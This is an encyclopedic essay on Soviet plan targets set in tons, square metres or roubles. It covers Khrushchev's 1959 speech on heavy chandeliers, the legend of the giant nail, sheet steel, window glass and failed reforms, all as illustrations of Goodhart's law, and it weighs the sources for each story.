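# Soviet heavy chandeliers and weight-based plan targets as an illustration of Goodhart's law

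## The chandeliers: how tonnage targets worked and what Khrushchev said in 1959

According to a much-repeated story, Soviet factories made chandeliers far too heavy because the state set their output targets in tons. Economists have long used this story, and similar ones about roofing iron, glass and nails, as examples of bad planning. Writers on artificial intelligence now use them to explain what goes wrong when a system optimizes a stand-in for what its designers want. The chandelier story is the best sourced of these. Nikita Khrushchev, then head of both the Soviet government and the Communist Party, described the chandeliers in a speech to the party's Central Committee on 29 June 1959.

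### Targets, bonuses and buyers

Soviet factories produced what their superiors ordered rather than choosing products by what sold. Harrison (2009) describes the chain of command in *Forging Success*, a study of false accounting by Soviet managers. The Politburo, the party's top committee, set the overall priorities. Planners turned these into production quotas for ministries and regions, which then divided the quotas among factories, farms and offices. An enterprise's plan target was the amount it had to produce in a given period, and most managers' income and reputation depended on the ratio of actual output to that target. The economist Alec Nove used the term "success indicator" for such a figure, by which superiors judged and paid an enterprise and its managers.

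Harrison notes that production quotas were usually set in roubles, at fixed plan prices, while quotas for farm and forestry products were set in weight or volume. A factory with a target in tons was therefore not typical, but tons were convenient for planners. To draw up a plan, they added together the material that every enterprise requested, compared the total with expected supply, and raised targets where supply fell short. They did this with simple arithmetic and under great time pressure. Weight gave them a common unit for products as different as a ballroom chandelier and a kitchen lamp, and the total weight also showed roughly how much metal the lamp factories would need.

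The economist Barry Ickes (2007), in *Lecture Note on the Command System*, writes the manager's reward as a rule with two branches. Let q be the factory's output and q* its plan target:

- if q is below q*, the manager receives a base amount, B₀;
- if q reaches or passes q*, the manager receives B₀ + B + α(q − q*).

B is a fixed bonus for meeting the plan, and α is the extra reward for each unit above it. This teaching model uses no actual rates from the 1950s, but it shows how the reward jumps at the target. A manager whose factory finished at 99 per cent of the plan earned no bonus, and one more per cent brought the whole of B. Plans also set quality requirements, but according to Ickes only the quantity target was binding, so managers under pressure gave up quality first.

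Managers also had reason to beat a target only slightly and keep quiet about any spare capacity, because planners tended to base the next target on the last result. A plant that made 100 tons of steel one year might have to make 106 the next.

In a market economy, a shop that cannot sell a clumsy lamp stops ordering it. Soviet buyers had little of this power. Planners pressed enterprises for as much output as possible, and the state covered the losses of those that overspent to fulfil the plan. Every factory therefore wanted more materials, and almost everything was scarce. Ickes writes that customers in that position "cannot afford to reject inferior quality goods". Industrial customers were no better off than households. In *Russia* (1964), the Marxist critic Tony Cliff quotes the American economist Joseph Berliner, who had interviewed former Soviet managers, as saying that few customers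 would dispute quality with a factory director, for fear of losing their supplier. Consumer goods also ranked low among the state's priorities. *The Demise of the Soviet Union* (2019) describes a narrow range of products and, outside the most closely watched projects, shoddy work, with measurable quantity replacing quality.

Tons of chandeliers were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what planners wanted, which was decent lighting for Soviet homes. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once someone uses it to control people or systems. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases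 to be a good measure." The total weight of the lamps leaving a factory is a fair guide to how many there are, but it becomes a much worse one when the plan is set in tons, because the factory can meet the plan by making each lamp heavier.

### The speech of 29 June 1959

Khrushchev was speaking at a plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee, which was discussing technical progress in industry. *Pravda*, the party's national newspaper, printed the text on 2 July 1959. *Zaria Vostoka*, the Russian-language daily in Tbilisi, began printing it the same day and finished in its next issue.

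A long section of the speech is about shoddy goods. Khrushchev read out a letter, dated 22 May, from an engineer named Antilikatorov, who had received a set of machines for growing maize. The seed drill, from the Krasnaya Zvezda works in Kirovograd, had a twisted frame, lacked four valve springs and had gears in the wrong positions. The engineer noted in brackets how he had fixed each defect, by filing down, straightening or fitting new parts, and then put the drill into service. Khrushchev remarked a little later that Soviet factories could not treat foreign customers like this, even capitalist ones, because they would complain and the factory would have to supply new parts at its own expense.

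Khrushchev came to the chandeliers after grumbling about house designs that differed only in their frills. He said factories had fallen into making chandeliers heavy, when they ought to be beautiful and adorn people's homes. The heavier the chandelier, the more the factory received, since each ton counted towards the value of its output. The newspaper text records laughter at this point. Factories fulfilled the plan by making chandeliers weighing many poods, he went on, but who needed this plan, and for whom did it shine? The more a factory exceeded its target, the more copper it used, he said, though copper was not needed everywhere and iron or wood would do. When someone in the audience called out "Plastics", Khrushchev answered that he was talking about iron, and that people could make things from it that others would enjoy looking at.

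A pood is an old Russian unit of about 16.4 kilograms. The word in the speech, *mnogopudovye*, means "of many poods", and Russians use it loosely for anything very heavy. An English version in which the chandeliers weigh "hundreds of kilos" is therefore more exact than the original, though compatible with it, since two hundred kilograms is about twelve poods. Other changes are smaller. Nove, who cites the *Pravda* text in his economic history of the Soviet Union, has over-large sofas where Khrushchev, a few lines later, spoke of armchairs.

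School materials depart further from what Khrushchev said. Save My Exams' *Light Industry, Chemicals & Consumer Goods Under Khrushchev*, revision notes for British pupils, links weight targets with thin sheet steel and describes the result as light fittings too heavy to hang on walls. In his account, the chandeliers were wasteful because of their copper, and he didn't mention anyone failing to hang one.

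### Why weight is easier to make than lamps

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose every chandelier takes 4 hours of wiring, assembly and finishing whatever its size, plus 0.05 hours for each kilogram of metal. The factory has a plan target of 20 tons.

| Weight of one chandelier | Hours per piece | Pieces needed for 20 tons | Total hours | Kilograms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 4.5 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 2.2 |
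| 50 kg | 6.5 | 400 | 2,600 | 7.7 |
| 200 kg | 14 | 100 | 1,400 | 14.3 |

If the factory switches from the 10-kilogram model to the 50-kilogram one, it saves 71 per cent of its labour but supplies 400 chandeliers instead of 2,000. With either model, it reports to the planners that it made 20 tons and fulfilled the plan.

The result does not depend on these particular figures. Write a for the fixed hours per piece, b for the hours per kilogram and w for the weight of a chandelier. Output by weight, per hour of work, is then

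w / (a + bw), which equals 1 / (a/w + b).

As w grows, a/w shrinks, so the whole expression rises. This holds for any positive a and b, so a heavier chandelier always counts for more output per hour. The gain from each added kilogram gets smaller, however. With the numbers above, output reaches 10 kilograms an hour when each chandelier weighs 80 kilograms, and it can never exceed 1/b, or 20 kilograms an hour. The formula leaves out practical limits that would stop a real factory at some weight, such as the problems of making very large castings and the limited number of buildings with high enough ceilings. If planners had set the target in pieces, it would have favored lighter chandeliers, since pieces per hour, 1 / (a + bw), fall as weight rises.

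The cost of copper hardly holds the factory back. All three rows of the table total 20 tons of metal, so a factory with a 20-ton plan could ask for the same allotment whichever model it meant to build. The waste lies in the amount of metal per lamp, which nobody measured. Going above the plan did take extra copper, as Khrushchev complained, but Cliff describes managers who routinely asked for more supplies than they needed and kept the surplus in reserve.

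A manager could meet the target with heavy chandeliers without lying. Harrison writes about *pripiski*, fictitious goods that managers "added on" to their reports. This was a crime, and Soviet courts convicted 242 people in such cases from October 1946 to January 1947. Heavy chandeliers did not carry that risk, because an inspector who weighed them would have found the report correct.

### Armchairs, machine frames and a bonus in Saratov

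Khrushchev's next example shows that counting money instead of tons had not solved the problem for furniture. Soviet customers, he said, often passed over Soviet furniture and looked for foreign pieces, which were more practical. Furniture factories had their plans set in roubles, so they had an incentive to build massive armchairs, which were heavier and therefore more expensive, and to which they could add all sorts of extras that cost money. A factory could also meet its plan with plain chairs, but it would have to make many more of them. Khrushchev punned that when people at the factory asked themselves "Armchairs or chairs?", the armchairs outweighed. He added that everyone understood this and talked about it a good deal, but the factories still chose armchairs.

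The rouble target failed here because of how officials set Soviet prices. As Ickes explains, they based prices on the average cost of production, left them unchanged for years, and did not adjust them when demand changed. A higher price mostly meant that more material and labour had gone into a product, not that buyers wanted it more. Under such prices, a target in roubles rewards padding much as a target in tons does, except that carving and upholstery count as well as bulk. Since roubles were the usual unit for production quotas, the armchair is a more typical Soviet case than the chandelier.

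Khrushchev then returned to weight targets, which he said planners set for many engineering products. He said machine frames were twice as heavy as necessary because the extra weight again helped fulfil the plan. He did not say which machines. If the claim is even roughly true, it matters more than the chandeliers, because machine building used far more metal than lighting did.

The most detailed case in the speech comes earlier and doesn't involve weight. A factory in Saratov was making an obsolete machine tool for cutting bevel gears, although designers had produced automated models in 1955 that were 50 per cent more productive. The factory kept making the old model because its production line was running smoothly, and a new model would have meant setting everything up again. The Saratov *sovnarkhoz* paid the staff several hundred thousand roubles in bonuses for exceeding the plan with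 these machines, including 21,000 to the director, Zakharov. (A *sovnarkhoz* was a regional economic council, one of 105 that Khrushchev's 1957 reform had put in charge of most industry.) Khrushchev thought the council should have docked Zakharov's pay instead, and he doubted that its chairman could sensibly explain the bonus.

Under Ickes's formula, the bonus followed because output had passed q*, and no term in it depends on whether the machine was still worth making. Retooling would have put the bonus at risk for some months. Even successful retooling would have brought little relief, because higher output in one year became the starting point for the next year's target. Cliff found the same complaint in the Soviet press of the period, where one writer observed that rewards for fulfilling the plan often became a way of "rewarding technical stagnation".

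### How far the passage can be trusted

Khrushchev was in a position to know how Soviet plans worked, and he spoke on the record. His audience included regional party leaders and perhaps factory directors, since he wondered aloud whether Zakharov was in the hall. They laughed at the chandeliers, most likely because they recognized the practice. But they may have been laughing at a joke they had heard before, and few of them would have wanted to correct the First Secretary on a point of fact.

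Khrushchev gave few details about the chandeliers. He named no factory and gave no year, no tonnage and no weight beyond "many poods". He was more specific about his other examples. For Saratov, he gave the works, the director, the product, the year of the better design and the size of the bonus, and for the seed drill he had a signed and dated letter. He also began the chandelier passage in the past tense, with what factories used to produce and how their output was valued, and then switched to the present, so a listener could not have told whether the rule was still in force in June 1959.

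Khrushchev was also arguing for new incentives. Directly after the machine frames, he called for conditions that would push people towards better organization and better models, and someone making that case picks the most ridiculous results of the old incentives. This is a reason to be cautious about how heavy the chandeliers were. It is a weaker reason to doubt that their makers had targets in tons, because his own planning officials could check that, and he had no need to invent it when he could cite the armchairs and the gear-cutting machines. The speech doesn't show how much heavier the rule made the chandeliers or how many factories made them.

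## The giant nail: a cartoon, a magazine report and a legend

The story of the Soviet nail factory is better known than that of Khrushchev's chandeliers, but its sources are weaker. In the usual version, planners judge the factory by the number of nails it makes, so it makes hundreds of thousands of tiny, useless ones. When they judge it by weight instead, it makes a few huge ones. A user of Skeptics Stack Exchange (2015), a website where people check popular claims, asked whether this factory ever existed. The user added that some people, including writers on AI, tell the story to show that a measure often misses what people want, while others tell it to make fun of central planning.

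The nail story's single enormous nail comes from a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine founded in 1922 that printed officially tolerated criticism of bad management. The switch from small nails to large ones appears in a 1957 report in the American magazine *Newsweek*.

### The cartoon and its date

The cartoon shows one gigantic nail at a factory. A worker asks who needs a nail like that. The manager replies that this is a trifle and the main thing is that they have fulfilled the nail plan *srazu*. An English translation on Skeptics Stack Exchange renders *srazu* as "immediately", but it can also mean "in one go". The second meaning suits the joke better, because the factory has met its whole plan with a single nail. Neither speaker mentions tons, so readers had to work out that the plan was set by weight, since one nail would hardly count towards a plan set by number of nails.

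Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange place the cartoon on page 5 of issue 5 of *Krokodil* for 1954, while other people online date it to about 1960. *Krokodil* came out three times a month, and a library's catalogue record dates issue 6 of 1953 to 28 February, so issue 5 of 1954 probably appeared around 20 February. The 1954 reference is more credible because it gives an issue and page number, but people may have copied it from one another without checking the magazine, so the date remains unsettled. None of these accounts names the artist.

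If the cartoon appeared in 1954, three years before the *Newsweek* report and five years before Khrushchev's speech, it could have influenced either. A cartoonist working in 1960 could instead have borrowed the idea from Khrushchev.

Later writers describe the picture in different ways. The economist Robert Heilbroner, in an encyclopedia entry on socialism on the economics website Econlib, describes a factory manager proudly showing off "a single gigantic nail suspended from a crane". He gives no issue or year, but he mentions the cartoon while discussing the 1960s, which may have encouraged the later dating. Myles Kelleher's textbook *Social Problems in a Free Society*, quoted on Skeptics Stack Exchange, describes the same proud manager, record output and crane in almost the same words. One description probably comes from the other, or both from a third, so they don't count as independent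 evidence of what the cartoon looked like.

The economist Paul Craig Roberts describes a grander scene in a memoir. Two giant cranes hold up the nail while the manager receives the Order of Lenin, the highest Soviet civilian decoration, for exceeding his tonnage. The caption mentions neither a medal nor tonnage. The medal changes the joke from a manager brushing off a worker's sensible question to the Soviet state honouring a manager for making a useless nail.

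### What *Krokodil* was allowed to mock

Chervyakov (2023), in *Must strike with laughter*, describes *Krokodil* as the Soviet Union's largest satirical magazine and a vital part of the propaganda machine. *Pravda*'s publishing house produced it, and the issue of 28 February 1953 had a print run of 350,000 copies.

Its editors could be hard on managers, however. Klinova and Trofimov (2017), in *Constructing a «Manager» Negative Image on Pages of Magazine «Krokodil» in 1953–1964*, went through all 432 issues from those twelve years and found 1,770 items that criticized people who ran parts of the economy. In 969 of them, about 55 per cent, the complaint was that managers harmed the economy or the state through waste, red tape or false reporting. Of these items, 607 were about local figures such as factory directors and collective-farm chairmen, far more than were about regional or central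 officials. Of the 607, 349 were about waste and careless use of resources.

The magazine's choice of subjects followed official campaigns. Its criticism of managers peaked in 1956 and 1957, after the party's Twentieth Congress called for more openness, and then declined, especially criticism of central officials. Klinova and Trofimov also compared the magazine with letters of complaint from Soviet citizens, who wrote much more about theft, unfairness and rude bosses, less about waste, and hardly ever about false reporting. *Krokodil* therefore gives a better idea of what the authorities wanted managers to stop doing than of what annoyed the public most.

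A cartoon about a foolish factory manager who wasted metal was well within these limits, but showing the state giving him the Order of Lenin would have been riskier, because it would have made the state look foolish too. *Anthropology of the Unsaid* (Grinko and Shevtsova, 2025) is a whole book about subjects that were forbidden to Soviet cartoonists. That risk is a further reason to suspect that Roberts, or someone he had heard the story from, added the medal.

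Historians use *Krokodil* as evidence of real problems. *And You Have Nothing to Do in the Sovnarkhoz* (Sobornov, 2011) uses its cartoons and satirical sketches to judge how well the industrial reorganization of 1957 to 1965 worked. Some items are specific enough to check. In August 1953, for example, the magazine named M. S. Sorotokin, the head of a mine-building trust in Prokopyevsk, who had telegraphed to Moscow that his trust had fulfilled its plan by 100 per cent. The claim was false, and the overstatement came to almost a million roubles. The nail cartoon gives no name, town or figure, so it is not evidence that a factory made such a nail. It is good evidence that factories making useless products to meet plan targets were a familiar complaint, because otherwise readers would not have understood the joke.

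Making a giant nail would also have been impractical for a factory. Nail factories' machines cut and shape wire, and can only make nails up to a certain size. A nail that needed a crane would have required different equipment, and the factory would have put its bonus at risk while installing it, much as the gear-cutter works in Saratov would have done by changing models. A target in tons gives a manager a reason to make the largest nails that the existing machines can produce, and the joke about a single giant nail exaggerates this.

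### The *Newsweek* report of 1957

The *Newsweek* passage, as Skeptics Stack Exchange quotes it, is about a nail factory at "Kubishev" on the Volga (this must be Kuibyshev, now Samara). The manager exceeded his production quota by making only small nails. When the "Construction Trust" reported a shortage of large nails, the authorities changed the quota from number to weight, and the manager switched entirely to large nails. The passage ends, "Seeing no quota advantage in medium nails, he had never made any."

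Nothing in this account is physically absurd. The large nails are ordinary ones that builders had asked for, and the trouble is that nobody can now get small ones. Even the detail about medium nails, which sounds like a punchline, follows from the incentives. Suppose, with invented figures, that one machine can make nails of three sizes:

| Size | Weight of one nail | Nails per minute | Grams per minute |
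|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 g | 300 | 300 |
| Medium | 5 g | 200 | 1,000 |
| Large | 20 g | 100 | 2,000 |

A manager who cares only about the target makes small nails if it is set by number and large nails if it is set by weight. Such a manager never makes medium nails, because they are second best under either target. A wire shortage adds to the advantage of small nails when the target is set by number, because a ton of wire yields a million small nails but only 50,000 large ones.

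This outcome depends on the manager being free to choose sizes. An enforced order for a fixed mixture would have made the factory produce some medium nails. Ickes's account of Soviet plans, in which only the quantity target was binding, suggests that a manager could often ignore such an order. Still, it is hard to believe that a working factory had never made a medium nail, and someone may have added this detail to improve the story.

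*Newsweek* gives a city, a reason for the change of target and the order of events. It does not name the manager, date the change or give any output figures, and the quoted passage gives no source for the story. One contributor to Skeptics Stack Exchange suggested that the story began as an urban legend or a comic and that *Newsweek* repeated it without checking. If the *Krokodil* cartoon dates from 1954, it is early enough to have been the source. But the cartoon and the report have little in common apart from nails and a self-satisfied manager. The cartoon has no change of target and no shortage, and the report has no giant nail. *Newsweek* more likely had some other source, perhaps a Soviet newspaper, a foreign visitor or a different joke.

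None of the later versions discussed here cites a Soviet newspaper or an archive for the Kuibyshev factory. Another contributor to the same discussion looked for a documented nail factory and did not find one, but did find a maker of chemical equipment, described in *Planning Problems in the USSR*, that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its plan was measured by weight. Nove, in *Problems and Prospects of the Soviet Economy*, describes a similar problem with window glass, which was too thick when the plan was in tons and too thin when it was in square metres. These cases make the *Newsweek* story more believable, since planners and managers in other industries behaved in the same way, but none of them involves nails.

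In his speech of June 1959, Khrushchev complained that smithies on collective farms were making their own horseshoe nails. This is evidence of a shortage, since farms with a reliable supply of factory-made nails would have had little reason to forge them, but it is not evidence of a target in tons. Factories may have preferred to make other sizes, but the planners could also have ordered too few horseshoe nails, or the metal could have gone to industries with a higher priority. The swing between small and large nails is plausible, but the *Newsweek* report is the only source for it.

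### How later versions gained details

By 1964, journalists were telling the story without naming a place. *Russia: Tomorrow Is Three Suits* (*Time* magazine, 1964) says that a nail factory tends to make the smallest sizes if its output is measured in millions of nails, and nothing but big ones if it is measured by weight. It adds that a quota in roubles would give Russia its first "Solid Gold Nail Factory". Khrushchev's armchairs illustrate the same problem.

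After the nails, *Time* gives a more specific example, with a named factory and figures. Employees at the Moscow Cable Factory had cut its copper use by 260 tons in a year. But the 1963 plan required the factory to hand over 590 tons more waste metal than it could supply without deliberately making scrap, and it had to pay a fine equivalent to $102,000. The difference in detail suggests that the magazine used the nails to explain how quotas worked and the cable factory to report an actual event.

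Kelleher's textbook is just as cautious about nails. It describes what a nail factory would do if numbers or weight alone decided its success, then mentions the cartoon. The only real case it describes is a Soviet factory that made 100,000 pairs of shoes for young boys instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes, because it could get more pairs out of its allotted leather and earn a bonus.

Some people trace the nail story to an article by Heilbroner in *The New Yorker* of 10 September 1990. Reason's *Magazines* (1990), a review of that month's periodicals, describes the article as a comparison of two economists of the 1930s, one of them Ludwig von Mises, who had argued that planners could never gather enough information to make socialism work. Whatever the article says about nails, it cannot be the story's origin, because *Newsweek* had printed its version 33 years earlier. Heilbroner's encyclopedia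 entry clearly presents the giant nail as a cartoon, so it cannot be cited as evidence of a real factory.

Others retold the cartoon as something a witness had seen. In the comments on Econlib's *Soviet Shoes* (2009), a blog post about Soviet consumer goods, one reader passed on a story from another website. Its writer recalled an economics professor from graduate school, more than twenty years earlier, who had supposedly visited the Soviet Union and watched a nail-plant manager receive the Order of Lenin for making thousand-pound nails. Roberts's description of the cartoon includes both the medal and the giant nails. The professor may well have told the class about the cartoon, and the student may have remembered it as a real ceremony. Another reader had heard about the picture from a Polish economics student who visited the United States in the late 1960s, but in that version the nail was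 on a flatbed railway car. A third reader thought the thousand-pound nails sounded like the old joke in which Soviet engineers proudly announce the world's biggest microchip.

A recent version dates the story to 1974. Curated SQL's *Goodhart's Law and KPIs*, a post on a blog for database specialists, quotes a writer named Alexander Arvidsson, who says that the Soviet Union set nail quotas in tons that year. In his account, factories made a few enormous nails, Moscow changed the quota to the number of nails, and the factories made millions of flimsy ones. The quoted passage gives no source. It also reverses the order of events in *Newsweek*, where the quota by number came first, and it describes the whole Soviet nail industry instead of one factory in Kuibyshev. Planners could have made the same mistake again in 1974, but *Newsweek* had already printed the story 17 years earlier.

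## Sheet steel, roofing iron, glass and paper: what economists recorded

The problems caused by plans in tons are better documented for steel and glass than for nails. Factories and building sites used steel and glass every day, and economists could follow them through Soviet statistics, decrees and officials' speeches. Nove's *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* described the problem in the journal *Economica* in 1958, a year before Khrushchev complained about chandeliers.

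Nove explains the cause in *An Economic History of the USSR* (1992). Planners in Moscow could not specify every size and type of every product, so many plans gave only a total in tons, square metres or roubles. They never had the time or information to calculate that total by adding up what each user needed, so they worked mainly from past output. Nove writes that it would be "a miraculous coincidence" if the goods users wanted added up to the planned total.

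### Steel sheet, paper and lorries

Nove's first example is steel sheet. Mills made it too heavy because their plan target was in tons, and filling orders for thin sheet could leave them short of the target. A square metre of steel weighs 7.85 kilograms for each millimetre of thickness, so a customer with 10,000 square metres to cover needs about 39 tons of half-millimetre sheet. If the customer has to accept one-millimetre sheet, the mill can report more than 78 tons.

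Road transport had plans in ton-kilometres, the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels, and Nove says that lorries made useless journeys to fulfil them. Five tons carried 40 kilometres count as 200 ton-kilometres. If the driver takes a 60-kilometre route to the same place, they count as 300, though the customer receives nothing extra. An empty lorry adds no ton-kilometres, so the useless journeys had to be detours with a load or trips with goods that nobody needed moved.

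Nove calls these examples "semi-anecdotal", and he gives sources for only some of them. He took the chandeliers and the furniture from Khrushchev's speech, citing *Pravda* of 2 July 1959, but gives no source for the steel sheet or the lorries. He later remarks that the planners' remedies and the trouble they caused could easily fill a book, and refers readers to one published in Moscow in 1965, *Dlya vsekh i dlya sebya* ("For Everyone and for Oneself"), by the aircraft designer Oleg Antonov.

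Nove was blunter in *The Soviet Economic System* (1977), where he called it "notorious" that Soviet sheet steel was heavy and thick, and said sheet glass and paper had suffered in the same way. The word "notorious" suggests that specialists already took this for granted. Nove gives no measured thickness for the paper. Thick paper wastes pulp and leaves printers with less to print on. A ton of paper covers about 16,700 square metres at 60 grams per square metre, but only 12,500 at 80 grams, a quarter less.

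Official figures exist for steel, though they concern the mix of products and not their thickness. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962), a chapter of a large American study of Soviet industrial growth, quotes a speech that Premier Nikolai Bulganin made to the Central Committee in July 1955. He said the Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy had beaten its 1954 plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons but had fallen short by 155,000 tons of special steel sections, 85,000 tons of rolled wire and 25,000 tons of rolled wheels. Those shortfalls total 265,000 tons, so the ministry must have produced 438,000 tons more than planned of other rolled products. Bulganin did not say what the surplus consisted of, so it could have been heavy plate or whatever the mills found easiest to roll.

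### Roofing iron

Retellings often mention roofing iron, thin sheet metal for covering houses, together with chandeliers. The roofing-iron story has no known source in a Soviet newspaper, decree or speech, and it usually comes without a factory or a date. Khrushchev did not mention roofing iron in the chandelier passage, and Nove did not include it in his list of examples. Nutter and colleagues mention it only to record that output had fallen by 1940 to a quarter of its 1913 level. Since roofing iron is a kind of steel sheet, someone may have applied the general complaint about sheet to a product that readers could picture. The story is plausible for the same reason as the sheet-steel one, but there is too little evidence to cite it as a separate case.

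### The plant in Tambov

A chemical-equipment factory in Tambov, a city south-east of Moscow, kept making heavier, inferior models to meet its weight target. Michael Ellman describes the case in *Planning Problems in the USSR*, drawing on Soviet publications, including a 1966 one by a writer named Zakruzhnyi. He treats rolled metal as a general problem of the same kind.

An invented example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the old apparatus weighs 10 tons, a new one that does the same work weighs 6 tons, and the plan is 1,200 tons. The factory can meet the plan with 120 of the old model or 200 of the new. If it modernizes, it has to find parts for and assemble two-thirds more machines to earn the same bonus.

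The Tambov case is more serious than the chandeliers. A heavy chandelier wastes copper but still gives light. Engineers often improve a machine by making it lighter, so a target in tons penalizes the factory for the improvement, and its customers keep using worse equipment for years.

### Glass in tons and in square metres

Glass is the best-documented case of what happened when planners changed the unit. *Reporting at the Enterprise Level* (Grossman, 1960), quoted by Nutter and colleagues, traces the history. Glassworks used various units until the early 1930s, when tons became standard for window glass, bottles, flasks and tumblers alike. Planners sensibly chose tons because they measured the raw materials and molten glass by weight. Measuring the finished product the same way let them easily calculate how much material a works needed and how fully it was using its furnaces.

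The works responded by making the thickest and heaviest glass they could. Glass and the alkalis used to make it were already scarce, and thicker panes used more alkali per window. On 2 April 1934, the Council of People's Commissars, the Soviet government, ordered that window glass be counted in square metres and glassware in pieces. Because the government passed a special resolution to address the problem, the glass case is much stronger evidence than any of Nove's unreferenced examples. Grossman also attributes the thick panes partly to technical difficulties, as the works were still learning a new continuous process for making sheet glass.

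After 1934, Soviet window glass kept getting thinner. By the mid-1950s it averaged about 2 millimetres, compared with about 2.7 in the United States. About 30 to 35 per cent of the flat glass sent to Soviet building sites seems to have arrived broken. Careless handling caused some of the breakage.

A millimetre-thick pane weighs about 2.5 kilograms per square metre, so a ton of glass makes 200 square metres at the Soviet thickness and 148 at the American one. A factory with a target in square metres could report 35 per cent more output from the same ton by making the thinner pane. But only 130 to 140 of those 200 square metres reached the builders unbroken. The thicker glass would have supplied at least as much unbroken glass if no more than about 5 to 12 per cent of it had broken.

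Square metres were still a better choice than tons, because a builder buys glass to fill an opening of a certain area. But the new unit did not account for strength, which the old one had rewarded too much. A minimum thickness would have dealt with this, but only if inspectors had enforced it even when that meant missing the quantity target.

### Attempts to repair the indicators

Planners knew about these problems and kept changing the rules. According to Nove, they told enterprises to meet users' demand, then made bonuses depend on producing the right assortment of products, lowering costs and keeping the wage bill within its limit. The cost target discouraged factories from improving a product if the better version cost more to make. Adding targets made conflicts between them more likely, but having fewer also caused problems. When frying pans or electric irons were not in the plan, factories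 tended to stop making them and use the capacity for goods that central planners had requested.

A better unit could sometimes help, as it did with soap. Before the revolution, Russian soap was about 85 per cent fatty acid, the part that does the cleaning. Manufacturers replaced more and more of it with cheap fillers, and by 1930 the average had fallen to about 40 per cent. Soviet statisticians allowed for this by counting output in standard soap of 40 per cent fatty acid, so a ton of soap at 80 per cent counted as two tons and extra filler added nothing to the total. This method requires a simple test for what matters in the product, and there is no laboratory test for whether a lamp is pleasant to live with.

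Planners also experimented with what Nove calls the "normed value of processing", a kind of value-added measure. It was meant to credit a factory with a standard amount for its own work on each product and exclude materials, so that extra copper or upholstery would earn it nothing. Nove lists it among the indicators that caused their own distortions. An obvious one is that a factory will prefer products whose standard allowance is generous for the work they take.

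The most ambitious attempt to fix the targets came in September 1965, when the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, announced a general reform. Harrison (2002) explains in *Economic Growth and Slowdown* that planners had until then judged most enterprises by the gross value of their output, whether or not anyone bought it. They would now judge them by sales, so that unsaleable goods no longer counted, and by value added, so that a factory gained nothing by using expensive materials. Bonus funds would depend on the surplus of revenue over costs. The planners also promised to keep targets stable for longer, so that a good year would not immediately bring a harder plan.

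The reform failed largely because of prices. Officials still set tens of thousands of wholesale prices from past production costs, and even after a price revision in 1966–67 these had little to do with scarcity. Suppose a pump and a valve both have an official price of 100 roubles, but the pump costs 95 to make and the valve 70. A manager who wants profit makes valves, even when builders have plenty of valves and no pumps, because the price of pumps does not rise when they run short. Harrison describes this happening on a large scale. Enterprises neglected underpriced goods that the country needed, so planners went back to direct orders. These orders overrode the contracts enterprises had made with one another, and managers concluded that the plan still mattered more than profit.

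Harrison calls the result a cycle of reforms and counterreforms, and the American economist Gertrude Schroeder called it a "treadmill". In another overhaul in July 1979, a decree made net output, again calculated from standard allowances, a leading indicator. Meanwhile, some planners found it easier to reach 100 per cent fulfilment by lowering the plan.

An experiment at the Shchekino chemical works began more promisingly. From 1967, the works could cut staff and share the saved wages among those who stayed, as long as it met its output plan. Within three years it had cut its workforce by about 15 per cent and more than doubled its output per worker. But once it had given up its spare labour, ministers kept changing the rules and planners took back the savings. By the early 1980s, the works was reportedly poor and failing. The "Shchekino system" had by then officially spread to 11,000 enterprises,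 but Harrison thinks few practised it. Managers could report joining the scheme while moving surplus workers to another part of the factory, so the number of participating enterprises was a poor guide to what had changed.

### How common the distortion was

The glass decree, Bulganin's figures and Khrushchev's speech leave little doubt that targets distorted production in some industries. It is harder to say how widespread this was, because many of the examples come from complaints in the Soviet press. Nove warned in 1956 that it was easy to collect such complaints into a picture that was "comforting for the complacent but fundamentally inaccurate". The authorities often publicized faults in one industry because they had started a campaign to improve it, or wanted to discredit its minister. Western firms had similar failures but could keep them private. Nove also blamed some bad workmanship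 on the speed of industrialization, which had filled the factories with half-trained former peasants.

Nutter and colleagues thought the warning sound but too strong. They noticed that complaints about many different products clustered in periods when industry was struggling to meet its plan, as in late 1956 and early 1957. Managers sacrificing quality to meet the quantity target would produce that pattern, whereas a campaign about one product, such as tractors or shoes, would not. Quality suffered most in low-priority goods, while steel, machinery and weapons generally improved.

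Their own statistical evidence is mixed. They found that Soviet coal in 1955 gave about 12 per cent less heat per ton than Russian coal in 1913, so output in tons exaggerated the growth in fuel. The main reason was a larger share of lignite, a cheap, low-grade coal, which planners might have wanted anyway. Official output of canned food rose about tenfold between 1913 and 1937, but the later figures included food such as pickles in barrels, and output of food in sealed containers rose only about sevenfold. Tonnage understated the growth in cement output between 1928 and 1937, because output of better grades grew faster than that of poor ones. Output valued at 1937 prices rose by 25 per cent more than output in tons.

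The study is also badly suited to finding goods that were too heavy, because it counts quality as higher when a product takes more resources to make. On that definition, a chandelier with twice the copper is generally a better one. Nutter and colleagues can much more easily show where manufacturers skimped, as with soap and cotton cloth.

Broader evidence comes from a CIA comparison of Soviet industrial plans with reported results for 1960 to 1979. Industry as a whole missed its growth target in only four years, yet output of nine key products, taken as a sample, fell short of plan more than 46 per cent of the time. Bulganin had described the same pattern in 1955, when he spoke of healthy-looking totals alongside shortages of particular goods. Some of this gap would exist even if managers were honest, since surpluses of one product offset shortfalls of another in any total, and a product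 can miss its plan because coal or spare parts did not arrive. The comparison shows that overall fulfilment was a poor guide to whether users got what they needed, but not how often this was because managers chose easier or heavier products.

### What it cost

Economists have had even more trouble estimating the loss. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman's *The Data* (1962), another chapter of the same study, concludes that Soviet reports generally overstated output, most of all for low-priority goods that were hard to measure, but does not estimate by how much. The authors still considered the figures usable for studying growth, partly because the state needed reasonably accurate reports to run the economy.

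Harrison calls Soviet production statistics "a strong illustration of Goodhart's law". He reports that estimates of Soviet income per head in the 1980s ranged from 12 to 57 per cent of the American level. Most of the spread among the non-Soviet estimates came from differences in how heavily economists marked down Soviet goods for low quality, lack of variety and shortages. Estimates of growth were much closer together.

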